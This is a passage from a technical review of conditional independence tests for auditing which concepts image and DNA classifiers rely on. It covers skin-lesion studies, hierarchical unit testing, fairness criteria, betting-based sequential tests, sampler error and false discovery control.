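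A failure to reject is also hard to interpret. Reimers notes that the method can miss features that matter only in combination, as in an exclusive-or, and effects that cancel out. In the 2020 study, Reimers and colleagues tested a classifier that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows and found no evidence that its output depended on the area or colour of the white throat markings or of the yellow patches near the eyes, with p-values between 0.33 and 0.45. They were not surprised, since networks often rely on features people would not choose. But they had only 120 photographs. The markings are also the main differences between the species, so much of their variation may disappear once the species is fixed.

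The experiment on everyday photographs included a partial check. Training randomly mirrored the images left to right, so an object's horizontal position should matter less than its vertical one. At a significance level of 0.001, the test found horizontal position relevant for 10 of 80 object classes and vertical position for 51.

### Skin-lesion classifiers

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), Reimers, Penzel and colleagues applied the method to two successful designs of skin-lesion classifier. They trained nine models for melanoma and six for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, using the first design. The second was an ensemble of five networks that scored eight diagnoses, making 23 outputs across both designs.

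The study tested the four features of the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, and dermoscopic structures (patterns such as streaks and globules). It also tested four features that a classifier should not rely on, including large colourful patches beside the lesion, which appear only in images of benign lesions. For each output and feature, the researchers ran three tests at level 0.01 and counted the feature as used if at least two rejected the null hypothesis.

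| Feature | Melanoma models (of 9) | Keratosis models (of 6) | Ensemble outputs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colourful patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The results for asymmetry and border are what we would expect if the models had learned the dermatologists' rule, which is meant for melanoma, not keratosis. The results for age and colourful patches are worrying, but each has more than one explanation. The researchers suggest that a network can estimate age from signs such as body hair. Lesions with the same diagnosis may also look different in older patients, and the network may be responding to the lesion itself. The patches come from a study of moles in children, which supplied over 9,000 of the 10,000 images in this part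 of the audit. Some of the benign images without patches may therefore also differ in the patient's age or the camera used.

As a control, the study included four features with little or no useful information, such as the orientation of the lesion in the image. The majority vote counted them as used in 3 of 92 cases according to the results table, but the text reports only 2. One of the three tests, which uses a kernel method to detect nonlinear relationships, did much worse. It rejected 12 of the 92 null hypotheses, when about one false rejection would be expected at level 0.01.

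The way this test accounts for the label may be partly responsible. As the study describes it, the test subtracts the class average from both the feature and the output, then compares the result with shuffled data. Subtracting averages is not enough if the classes differ in spread. For example, suppose that after subtraction both quantities are always 0 for benign lesions, and for melanomas each is independently +1 or −1. They are independent within each class, but over the whole data set, whenever one is 0 the other is too. Shuffling the values only within each class would avoid this error.

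This affects how to interpret the result for dermoscopic structures. The kernel test rejected for 20 of the 23 outputs, but a test for linear association rejected for only four. Reimers and colleagues infer that many different structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any diagnosis. A difference in spread between the classes could also produce this pattern.

A class label is still easier to hold fixed than a set of continuous concept scores, because it is discrete. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the limits on testing conditional independence do not apply in that case. Shuffling within each class then gives a valid test.

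The results also depend on the data and on how the analyst measures a feature. In 2020, Reimers and colleagues tested a classifier of the first design on a different set of images and found symmetry relevant for keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632), the opposite of the later result. That experiment used a single test at level 0.05. "Colour" in the 2021 study meant the number of different colours in the lesion. When Reimers also took brightness and saturation into account, many of the classifiers did appear to use colour.

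### How the features change during training

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (2022), repeated the tests throughout training. They again used a majority vote of three tests, but their kernel test shuffled values within each class. Their first network was small and had 100 inputs, only two of which determined the label. The tests initially found that the output depended on 26 inputs. The number fell to three when the network had learned an approximately linear rule, and to the correct two after 45 passes through the data. A network with random weights normally depends at least slightly on every input, so the initial 26 were only the dependences that the tests could detect with 1,000 examples.

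They then trained two networks to detect melanoma using more than 33,000 images. One started from random weights and the other from weights learned on everyday photographs. The pre-trained network was already associated with a quarter of the twelve features before it was trained on any skin lesions. After about 200 batches of images, both networks were associated with roughly 60 per cent of the features, including colour. By the end of training, both were associated with age, sex, skin colour and colourful patches. Among the other medical features, the pre-trained network relied more on the border, and the one started from random weights relied more on dermoscopic structures. A second network trained from random weights gave very similar results, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

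Both networks also appeared to use the image's identification number in the archive. The number isn't in the image, so it can't cause the output. Penzel and colleagues explain that images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number is a proxy for the source. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the feature is a cause. They conclude, more cautiously than the 2020 study, that a rejection shows that the model uses some information contained in the feature, not that changing the feature would change the prediction.

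Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues report a similar case in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (2023), which audits models that judge from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. The models' output depended on the diameter of the cauliflower's head, even among plants with the same true label. But leaves hide the head from the camera, so the models must respond to something visible that is associated with the head's size.

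The audit was still useful for comparing models. The original model's output depended on the photograph's date. The test detected no such dependence in an adjusted version, which reversed predictions that seemed unreliable and raised accuracy from 72 to 88 per cent. But with only 194 test images, the test could have missed a weaker dependence.

Researchers have to change a feature to find out how changing it affects a classifier's prediction. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes a method that generates versions of an image with gradually more of a property and measures how the prediction changes from one version to the next.

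### Holding the rest of a layer fixed

CUTTIE starts from the network's own units instead of a list of named features. A unit is one of the feature detectors in a layer, and each unit has a score for every input. For a cluster C of units, the null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ S_C | S_-C

where S_C contains the scores of the units in the cluster and S_-C those of all the other units in the layer. Y is the measured response that the network was trained to predict. A rejection therefore means that the cluster carries information about the real response that the rest of the layer lacks.

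The procedure first arranges the units in a tree, so that units with strongly correlated scores are close together. The root is the whole layer and the leaves are single units. The procedure starts testing at the root, and tests the two parts of a cluster only if the test rejects for that cluster. If the layer has M units, the significance level for a cluster of |C| units is α|C|/M. With 32 units and α = 0.05, the level is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a cluster of eight and about 0.0016 for a single unit.

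These levels keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection in the tree, at or below α. The largest clusters whose null hypotheses are true, meaning those not inside another such cluster, do not overlap, so their significance levels add up to at most α. The procedure can make a false rejection lower in the tree only after rejecting the null hypothesis of one of these clusters. The guarantee requires valid p-values and a tree built from separate data. The p-values come from a test called the generalised covariance measure.

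The user can score a unit by its activation or its relevance. Activation measures how strongly the unit responds to the part of the input that matches it best. Relevance measures how much of the output for a given class passes through the unit. A unit that the rest of the network doesn't use can have a high activation, but its relevance is zero.

A simulation shows the difference. The researchers inserted 32 short patterns at random into DNA sequences and built a network with one unit for each pattern. They decided which patterns influenced the true responses and which units the network used. With enough data, CUTTIE gave these results:

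| Units | Pattern affects the true response | Network uses the unit | Found with activations | Found with relevance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 17–24 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25–32 | No | No | No | No |

Units 17–24 are shortcuts that the network relies on, although they carry no information about the true response. CUTTIE is designed to leave them out, but an auditor may be looking for them. If we replaced Y with Ŷ in the null hypothesis and used activations, units 1–8 and 17–24 would be important and units 9–16 would not.

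In another version of the simulation, the patterns of the shortcut units had a correlation of 0.5 with patterns that affected the response. A test of each unit with nothing held fixed selected shortcuts, and its family-wise error rate approached 1, while CUTTIE's stayed close to 0.05. But when CUTTIE used relevance scores and at least 2,000 sequences, it also selected units 21–24. These shortcuts were correlated with units 9–12, which the network ignores. Because those units had no relevance, the procedure removed them before testing, and units 21–24 then carried information that no other remaining unit provided. The rejections were correct for the null hypothesis being tested, but the shortcuts were only proxies. "Savanna" became important in the same way when the user removed "stripes" from the list.

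The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is in 12 zebrafish embryo cell types. They tested the relevance scores on 18,000 sequences, the 1,500 most specific to each cell type, and the procedure selected 112 of the network's 352 units. The family-wise error rate over all five layers was at most 2.5 per cent. Because they subtracted the average over cell types from each response, the selected units give information about differences between cell types, not about overall accessibility.

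After this selection, the researchers investigated what the units represent by matching the patterns that activated them to a database of known binding sites. One unit selected for endoderm cells, for example, matched the binding site of GATA2, a protein with a known role in those cells. Such matches support the results, but the error guarantee covers only the selection of units, not their names. Teneggi and Sulam instead start with a named concept and then test it.

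### The true label in place of the prediction

Testing the true response makes sense for biologists who want to know which DNA patterns matter in real cells. In an audit of a classifier, the same substitution can be a mistake. The weights of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, fitted to the true labels, relate to this hypothesis:

Y ⊥ Z_j | Z_-j

The weights are computed without the classifier g, so they would stay the same if a developer kept the encoder but replaced the classifier. This supports Teneggi and Sulam's objection that the weights do not explain the original model.

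A good classifier brings the answers to the two questions closer together, but they can still differ. Suppose there are two classes and the output is always the correct probability that Y = 1 given the embedding. Then, among images with the same concept scores, the average output equals the share with Y = 1. If the output is conditionally independent of a concept, this average doesn't vary with the concept, so the label is also conditionally independent of it.

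The converse is false. The dog classifier described earlier outputs 0.5 for every indoor photograph and 0.1 or 0.9 equally often for outdoor ones. If these probabilities are correct, half of the photographs in each setting show a dog, so the label is independent of "outdoors". The output still depends on "outdoors", because its values are further from 0.5 for outdoor photographs, but a test that used the label would not detect this dependence.

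Running both tests with the same conditioning set can reveal more than running either alone. A concept that matters for the output but not for the label may be a shortcut, like units 17–24 in the simulation, though the dog example shows that the explanation can be harmless. A concept that matters for the label but not for the output may be one the classifier has failed to use, like units 9–16. In both cases, one of the results is a failure to reject, so the auditor should first check that that test had enough power.

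### The same hypotheses in fairness research

If the feature is a protected attribute A, two of these null hypotheses are well-known fairness criteria. Independence, Ŷ ⊥ A, is demographic parity. Separation, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, requires the output to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same true label. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

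The two criteria can conflict. Suppose 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women scanned have cancer. A model calls back 80 per cent of the patients with cancer and 10 per cent of those without, regardless of sex. It satisfies separation, but it calls back 24 per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women, so it violates independence.

Different thresholds would not resolve the conflict. If a model that satisfies separation calls back a share t of patients with cancer and a share f of those without, it calls back 0.2t + 0.8f of the men and 0.1t + 0.9f of the women. These two shares are equal only if t = f, in which case the call-back carries no information about cancer.

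Reimers applies this choice to training networks to ignore a known source of bias. Existing methods usually penalise dependence between the prediction and the bias variable. He proposes penalising only the dependence that remains given the true label. Under certain assumptions about how the bias arises, he proves that the best possible classifier satisfies the conditional criterion but not the unconditional one. The cancer example makes this plausible, since a model that made no mistakes would call back 20 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women.

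Separation and label-conditional relevance are the same null hypothesis, but researchers draw different conclusions from a rejection. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses the attribute, which requires the causal argument above. A fairness auditor concludes only that scores differ by sex among patients with the same diagnosis, which follows from the rejection alone. The hospital model that responds only to nodule size doesn't use sex, but it will give healthy men higher scores than healthy women if harmless nodules tend to be larger in men. Similarly, the 2021 results for age are evidence that scores differ by age among patients with the same diagnosis, whether or not the classifiers estimate age.

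A fairness auditor also hopes that the null hypothesis is true, but failing to reject it does not establish that. To support a claim of fairness, the auditor should estimate the difference between the groups and show that it is acceptably small even at the upper end of the margin of error.

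## How the hypotheses are tested and what each test assumes

Teneggi and Sulam test all three null hypotheses by betting against them. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and in each round bets part of it that the null hypothesis is false. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the bettor is unlikely to gain much wealth. The test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

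In round t, the bettor chooses a fraction v_t before seeing the new data. The data then determine a payoff κ_t between −1 and 1, and wealth changes as follows:

K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + v_t κ_t), with K_0 = 1

| Round | Fraction v | Payoff κ | 1 + vκ | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.46 |

If every payoff were 0.6, wealth would pass 20 in the twelfth round.

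### Why the auditor can stop at any time

The game is fair if, under the null hypothesis, the average payoff in each round is zero given everything that happened before. The average of 1 + vκ is then 1 for any choice of v, so expected wealth stays at 1, and no rule for when to stop can raise it above 1.

Suppose the bettor starts with wealth 1, stops if it reaches 20, and otherwise plays until the data run out. If the chance of reaching 20 were 6 per cent, expected final wealth would be at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, because wealth is never negative. But expected wealth in a fair game stays at 1, so the chance is at most 5 per cent. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for any number of rounds.

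An ordinary p-value is not valid if an auditor keeps checking it as data arrive and stops once it falls below the threshold. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, describe the temptation to collect more data when a p-value is close to the threshold. An auditor who runs a standard test at level 0.05 after each of five equal batches has about a 14 per cent chance of a false rejection. With a betting test at the same level, the auditor can check after every image, and the chance is still at most 5 per cent.

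The bettor's wealth when the test stops is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a small one may only mean that the bettor had too little data or made poor bets.

Betting too much can shrink a bettor's wealth even when the odds are favourable. Suppose the payoff is 0.9 with probability 0.6 and −0.9 with probability 0.4. With v = 1, each loss removes 90 per cent of the wealth, which shrinks towards zero. With v = 0.2, wealth grows by about 2 per cent per round and reaches 20 after about 150 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam set the fraction with the online Newton step, which starts at v = 0 and adjusts v after each payoff. A bad rule reduces the test's power, but a fair game stays fair as long as the rule sets each bet using only earlier rounds.

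### Where the payoffs come from

In each round, the test compares real data with a counterpart that has the same distribution if the null hypothesis is true. A function ρ_t, learned from earlier rounds, gives high values to data that look real and low values to data that look like counterparts. The payoff is

κ_t = tanh(ρ_t(real) − ρ_t(counterpart))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, we could swap the real data and the counterpart without changing their joint distribution, so a difference of 0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3. Because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), the payoffs from opposite differences cancel, and the average payoff is zero whatever ρ_t is. The three procedures differ in what they compare.

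| Procedure | Importance tested | Real data | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIT | Global | Outputs and scores of two images | The same outputs with the two scores swapped |
| c-SKIT | Global conditional | Output, Z_j and Z_-j of one image | The same, with Z_j redrawn given Z_-j |
| x-SKIT | Local conditional | Output for an embedding that shares the input's scores on S and j | Output for an embedding that shares its scores on S only |

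SKIT, the sequential kernelized independence test, existed before. Teneggi and Sulam developed c-SKIT and x-SKIT from it.

The simplest version of SKIT uses the covariance between output and score in earlier images, C. For two new images, the payoff is then

κ = tanh(C × (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) × (z₁ − z₂))

If the covariance has been positive so far, this is a bet that the image with the higher score also has the higher output. In the two-dimensional example from the background section, image A has a stripe score of 0.96 and an output of 2.0, and image C has a score of 0 and an output of −0.4. If the factor C is 0.3, the payoff is tanh(0.3 × 2.4 × 0.96), or about 0.6, as in the first round of the table above. If the score were independent of the output, the two outputs would be just as likely to be swapped, which would give a payoff of −0.6.

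### Kernels

Covariance misses many kinds of dependence, so Teneggi and Sulam use kernels. A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two data points are. The function ρ_t is the average similarity of a point to earlier real data minus its average similarity to earlier counterparts.

This choice comes from a distance between distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each kernel defines a class of functions, and the MMD between P and Q is the largest difference in average that any function in the class can produce:

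MMD(P, Q) = max over ρ of (E_P[ρ] − E_Q[ρ])

The maximizing function is proportional to the difference in average similarity, so the bettor uses the function that has best separated real data from counterparts so far.

The linear kernel, k(a, b) = ab, gives the covariance bet above. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), falls from 1 toward 0 as a and b move apart. It is "characteristic", which means its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

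The dog classifier that outputs 0.5 indoors and either 0.1 or 0.9 outdoors shows the difference. Suppose half of the photographs are outdoors. The covariance between the output and "outdoors" is zero, so a bettor with the linear kernel has nothing to exploit. Now take an RBF kernel so narrow that it counts only equal values as similar. Once the bettor has seen enough photographs, ρ is the share of photographs with a given combination minus the share expected under independence:

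- 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for an output of 0.5 indoors
- 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 for an output of 0.9 outdoors
- 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for an output of 0.5 outdoors
- 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 for an output of 0.9 indoors

If one photograph is indoors with output 0.5 and the other is outdoors with output 0.9, the real pair has a total of 0.375 and the swapped pair has a total of −0.375. The payoff is tanh(0.75), about 0.64. If both photographs come from the same setting, swapping changes nothing and the payoff is zero, so the bettor never loses. With v = 0.5, wealth passes 20 after eleven mixed pairs, which takes about 44 photographs in all.

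An uninformative kernel reduces the test's power but not its validity, since the payoffs still average zero under the null hypothesis. In one of Teneggi and Sulam's simulations, c-SKIT with a linear kernel never rejected the null hypothesis, no matter how strong the dependence was. Power also depends on the kernel's width σ, because a very large σ makes all points look alike, while with a very small σ hardly any two continuous scores count as similar. Teneggi and Sulam set σ from the distances between observations, using the median in some experiments and the 90th percentile in others.

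### Redrawing scores and embeddings

In the wildlife collection, redrawing the stripe score sometimes pairs an output of 1 with a low stripe score, which never happens in the real data. The bettor in c-SKIT wins whenever such a pair appears. Redrawing the savanna score creates no difference from the real data that the bettor could exploit.

In x-SKIT, the counterpart is another output. For the husky whose face is hidden in snow, the output is always 0.8 when both the face and the snow match, and 0.8 or 0.2 when only the face matches. With the same narrow kernel, ρ is 0.5 for an output of 0.8 and −0.5 for 0.2. The payoff is tanh(1), about 0.76, when the two outputs differ, which happens in half of the rounds, and zero otherwise. With v = 0.5, the test therefore needs about 20 rounds.

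The classical alternative to c-SKIT is the conditional randomization test from *Panning for Gold*. It redraws the score for every image in the data set, typically about 100 times, computes a measure of dependence on the real data and on each redrawn data set, and ranks the real value among the others. c-SKIT draws one new score per image and stops as soon as it can reject. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) had already turned the randomization test into a game whose payoffs depend on whether the real score helps to predict the outcome better than a redrawn one. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports that early stopping can keep the average sample size of such tests at or below that of the classical test.

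### Why a conditional test needs an assumption

SKIT assumes only that the images are independent draws from the population. Swapping scores between images gives a fair game for any distribution of outputs and scores. No similar method works for conditional independence with continuous scores. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018; journal version 2020) proves the theorem mentioned in the background section. The theorem applies at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded. It requires the conditioning variable to be continuous, though the output and the score for concept j may be discrete.

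The proof starts with a test that rejects with probability above α for some population in which output and score are conditionally dependent. Shah and Peters construct a second population whose samples look almost identical, but in which the far-off digits of the conditioning variable encode the score. The conditioning variable then determines the score, so the null hypothesis is true. Because the samples are so similar, the test also rejects this true null hypothesis with probability above α.

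*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two variables are each the sum of independent noise and the thirtieth decimal digit of a third variable, C. The two are independent given C, but anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will conclude that they are strongly dependent and that C is irrelevant.

He and colleagues argue that such contrived populations do not explain why conditional tests so often fail on ordinary data. They attribute the failures of a popular family of kernel tests to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the conditioning variable. In two simulations at level 0.05, the tests falsely rejected 21 and 10 per cent of the time. The rate was higher when the same features drove both the averages and the dependence that the test was meant to detect.

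Choosing a kernel for its power can increase false rejections. With 200 training examples, some kernel widths led to many false rejections, and the selection method tended to favour those widths because the errors looked like a signal. With 1,000 training examples, the error rate stayed under control at every width.

c-SKIT avoids these problems by assuming that its sampler draws Z_j from the correct distribution given Z_-j. The game is then fair whatever the classifier does and whatever kernel the analyst picks.

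### Regressions instead of a sampler

The generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters propose in the same paper, needs no sampler. The analyst predicts the output from the other concepts, and separately predicts the score for concept j from them. For each image i, the two prediction errors give a product:

R_i = (output − predicted output) × (score − predicted score)

The test statistic is

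T = √n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R)

Under the null hypothesis, T is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the test rejects at level 0.05 if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The main condition is that the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the conditional averages shrinks faster than 1/n, so one accurate regression can make up for a weaker one. For example, if n = 10,000, the products of the residuals have a standard deviation of about 1, and both mean squared errors are 0.001, their combined bias can shift T by at most about 0.1. If both errors are 0.05, the shift can be as large as 5, which is more than enough to reject a true null hypothesis.

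This test can detect a dependence only if the output and the score have a non-zero average covariance once the other concepts are fixed. It misses "red left shoe", whose covariance with the output is −0.25 when the right shoe is red and 0.25 when it is blue, because these average to zero. A simulation by He and colleagues uses a smoother version, in which the correlation rises and falls with the conditioning variable like a sine wave. A weighted version of the test can detect such dependences by giving opposite weights to the cases with positive and negative covariance, but the analyst must first learn those weights from data.

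Testing whether the prediction errors are independent, and not just uncorrelated, can falsely reject conditional independence. Shah and Peters give an example in which each variable is independent noise multiplied by the same conditioning variable. The two variables are conditionally independent, but their errors tend to be large at the same time and so are not independent. The early kernel test for skin lesions had the same weakness.

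Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*, train a generative network to sample one variable given the conditioning variable, and a second network to predict the average outcome. As with the generalised covariance measure, the test requires the product of the two networks' errors to be small. Its null hypothesis is weaker than conditional independence, because it states only that the average outcome does not change with the sampled variable once the conditioning variable is fixed.

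| Test | What the analyst must know or estimate | "Red left shoe" | "Outdoors" for the dog classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-SKIT with an RBF kernel | Distribution of Z_j given Z_-j | Can detect | Can detect |
| Generalised covariance measure | Averages of Ŷ and Z_j given Z_-j | Misses | Misses |
| Test by Zhang and colleagues | Distribution of Z_j and average of Ŷ, both given Z_-j | Can detect | Misses |

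*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* uses the generalised covariance measure because the regressions it needs are easier to obtain than a sampler for hundreds of network units. A sampler is more feasible for a list of 20 concepts, and c-SKIT, which relies on one, can detect more kinds of dependence. However, c-SKIT's guarantee depends on how accurate the sampler is.

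### What a wrong sampler does

*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the Type I error of the conditional randomization test is at most α plus the total variation distance between the true and the estimated distribution of all the redrawn scores together. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event.

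Small errors in the sampler add up over many images. Suppose the true distribution of Z_j given Z_-j is normal and the sampler's mean is off by 2 per cent of a standard deviation. The total variation distance between the true and sampled distributions is 0.008 for one image but about 0.22 for 800 images, so the bound on the Type I error rises from 0.05 to 0.27.

*Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* shows that a sequential test with at most N samples has the same worst-case inflation of Type I error as a randomization test with N samples. Without that limit, if the sampler is slightly wrong and never improves, a bettor who plays forever can learn to exploit its errors and may eventually reject a true null hypothesis with near certainty. Testing without a sample limit therefore depends on a correct sampler.

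The bound describes the worst case, in which the test is as sensitive as possible to the sampler's errors. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) left a closer analysis to future work. In 2026, Reyero-Lobo and colleagues derived tighter bounds because they considered the earlier ones too pessimistic to be useful in practice.

### How Teneggi and Sulam estimate the distributions

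For c-SKIT, Teneggi and Sulam compare an image with a collection of training images. Each training image gets a weight w_i that depends on how closely its other concept scores match. The sampler picks one training image at random according to these weights, takes its score for concept j and adds a little normal noise. The effective number of images behind each draw is

n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i²

If 2,000 images had equal weights and all the others had zero weight, n_eff would be 2,000. Teneggi and Sulam use this value in all their experiments on real photographs that use this sampler. In Imagenette, 2,000 is about a fifth of the 9,469 training images, and many of those 2,000 can match the image only roughly.

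Berrett and colleagues discuss the common practice of grouping continuous values into bins and shuffling within each bin. This can produce false rejections, because independence given the exact value doesn't imply independence given the bin. A large n_eff has a similar effect, because the sampler mixes images with different scores on the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam note that a larger n_eff weakens the conditioning, and that in the limit the sampler ignores the other concepts.

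In the limit of large n_eff, the sampler redraws the savanna score without regard to stripes, and c-SKIT could reject the null hypothesis even for a broken model that gives every image an output of 0.3. In the wildlife collection, 16 per cent of images have high scores for both stripes and savanna, but only 6.4 per cent of the redrawn counterparts would. The bettor could win by exploiting this difference, even though the output never changes. A smaller n_eff gives closer matches, but each draw then relies on fewer images, so the estimate becomes noisier.

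An auditor can look for this problem by replacing the model's outputs with random numbers and running c-SKIT again. The null hypothesis is then true for every concept, so a rejection rate clearly above α means the sampler is causing false rejections. This check needs the same number of images as the real test, because errors that can't be detected with 100 images may be detectable with 800.

Berrett and colleagues' conditional permutation test is a more robust way to use an estimated distribution. It shuffles the observed scores among the images instead of drawing new ones, favoring arrangements that are plausible given the other variables. In the worst case, a wrong estimate inflates its Type I error no more than it inflates that of the conditional randomization test.

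To produce an embedding, the x-SKIT sampler first draws a full set of concept scores that agrees with the input on the chosen concepts, then takes the embedding of the training image with the nearest scores. The classifier therefore receives only embeddings of real images, but their scores on the chosen concepts may not exactly match the input's.

Another difficulty is that the analyst can run x-SKIT for any number of rounds without new photographs. In a finite collection, the two groups of embeddings will almost always have slightly different outputs, even if the null hypothesis is true in the population. Over thousands of rounds, the test would detect this difference and reject the null hypothesis. Teneggi and Sulam reduce the problem by stopping after 200 or 400 rounds, but the right maximum depends on the size of the collection.

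### Testing many concepts

If all 20 concepts on a list are unimportant and we test each at level 0.05, we expect up to one false rejection. Teneggi and Sulam therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. If there are no rejections, the share counts as zero.

With m concepts, a set of s concepts can be rejected if each has an e-value of at least m/(αs). For 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the threshold is 400 for one rejection, 200 for two, and 20 if all are rejected. Because 400 is 20 squared, wealth that grows at a constant percentage rate takes twice as long to reach 400 as to reach 20.

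This rule works even if the e-values depend on each other, which matters because concept scores usually do. The e-BH procedure is the standard way to apply it, and it rejects the largest acceptable set. If two concepts have a wealth of 250 and the rest have less than 100, e-BH rejects both because each exceeds 200.

Teneggi and Sulam use a greedy version instead. It first selects the concept whose wealth reached 400 earliest, then the remaining concept that reached 200 earliest, then 133, and stops when no concept qualifies. It would reject neither of the two concepts with a wealth of 250 if their wealth had never been higher, because neither reached 400.

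In another respect, the greedy version accepts concepts too easily. Suppose "tusks" reaches a wealth of 200 in round 50 and then falls to 3, while "stripes" reaches 400 in round 300. The procedure accepts "stripes" first, and then "tusks" because of its earlier peak. Whether that peak counts depends on the result for "stripes" 250 rounds later. Wealth is guaranteed to be an e-value only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on later rounds. The highest wealth a bettor reaches is not an e-value, because its expected value can exceed 1.

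The usual proof for e-values therefore doesn't cover the greedy procedure as written. By Ville's inequality, 1 divided by the peak wealth is still a valid p-value. Under arbitrary dependence, the standard bound on the false discovery rate for p-values with these thresholds is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or about 0.18 instead of 0.05. The actual rate may be much lower. An auditor can keep the 0.05 bound by applying e-BH to the wealth of all concepts at the same moment, such as when the data run out. "Tusks" would then have a wealth of 3 and would not be rejected.

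Stopping all the tests at the same time does not by itself make them valid. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that a game can be fair to someone who watches one hypothesis but not to someone who watches them all. If the test for "stripes" has used images that the test for "tusks" has not yet seen, an auditor who watches both may know something about how the second game will go. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) also requires every game to be fair given the same shared information. An audit easily meets this condition if the images are independent draws and every test goes through them in the same order, because past images then give no information about the next one for any concept.

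### Does faster rejection mean greater importance?

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject the null hypothesis. They argue that a stronger dependence is easier to detect, so a concept is more important if its test needs fewer images to reject. They add that p-values don't measure the size of an effect, and that two concepts whose null hypotheses are rejected at the same level can't be ranked by that level alone. They acknowledge that guarantees about the rejection times of their tests are an open question.

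If the logarithm of wealth grows by r per image on average, wealth reaches 20 after about 3/r images. A stronger dependence makes r larger, but other things also affect r.

Reyero-Lobo and colleagues calculate the growth rate for a bet that compares prediction errors with the real score and with a redrawn one. If Δ is the average increase in error after redrawing and σ² is the variance of the error with the real score, then for weak effects and the best betting fraction

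r ≈ Δ² / (2(σ² + Δ²))

Suppose redrawing "tail" raises the error by 0.02, with σ = 0.1, and redrawing "paws" raises it by 0.04, with σ = 0.4. The test rejects after about 156 images for "tail" and 605 for "paws", although "paws" has twice the effect. Rejection time therefore depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise. P-values also depend on this ratio, so with equal sample sizes, ranking concepts by their exact p-values would often give a similar order.

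Rejection time also depends on the design of the test. In the wildlife collection, c-SKIT with the narrow kernel wins at most 16 per cent of the stake on each successful bet about stripes, because the differences in ρ are small and tanh hardly changes small numbers. Even with v = 1, which is safe here because the bettor never loses, the test needs about 103 images once it has learned ρ. Replacing tanh with the sign of the difference is also valid. Each win then doubles the wealth, and the test needs only about 21 images with the same classifier and photographs. A kernel can also suit one concept better than another and so move it up the ranking.

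Near-synonyms such as "stripes" and "striped" each add little information once the other is known, so c-SKIT is slow to reject for both, even if the classifier depends entirely on stripes. If the sampler estimates a concept's distribution badly, the test may reject quickly for that concept even though the null hypothesis is true.

Rejection times also vary by chance. Teneggi and Sulam reduce this variation by averaging over 100 repetitions, but even a stable ranking can reflect noise or kernel fit. Quick rejections are a reasonable guide to which concepts to examine first. To show that one concept matters more than another, an auditor should choose a measure of size, such as the average change in the output or the conditional mutual information, and estimate how much the two concepts differ on it, with a margin of error.

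## What the tests found in synthetic data and image classifiers

Teneggi and Sulam first ran their tests on two synthetic data sets, where they knew which null hypotheses were true. They then ran them on photographs of animals, birds and everyday objects, where nobody knows for certain which concepts are important.

### Three scores and a formula

The first data set has three concept scores. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and normal with variance 1, and their means are 1 and −1. Z₃ equals Z₁ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The output is

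Y = S(β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃) + noise

where S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Setting one quantity to zero makes each null hypothesis true.

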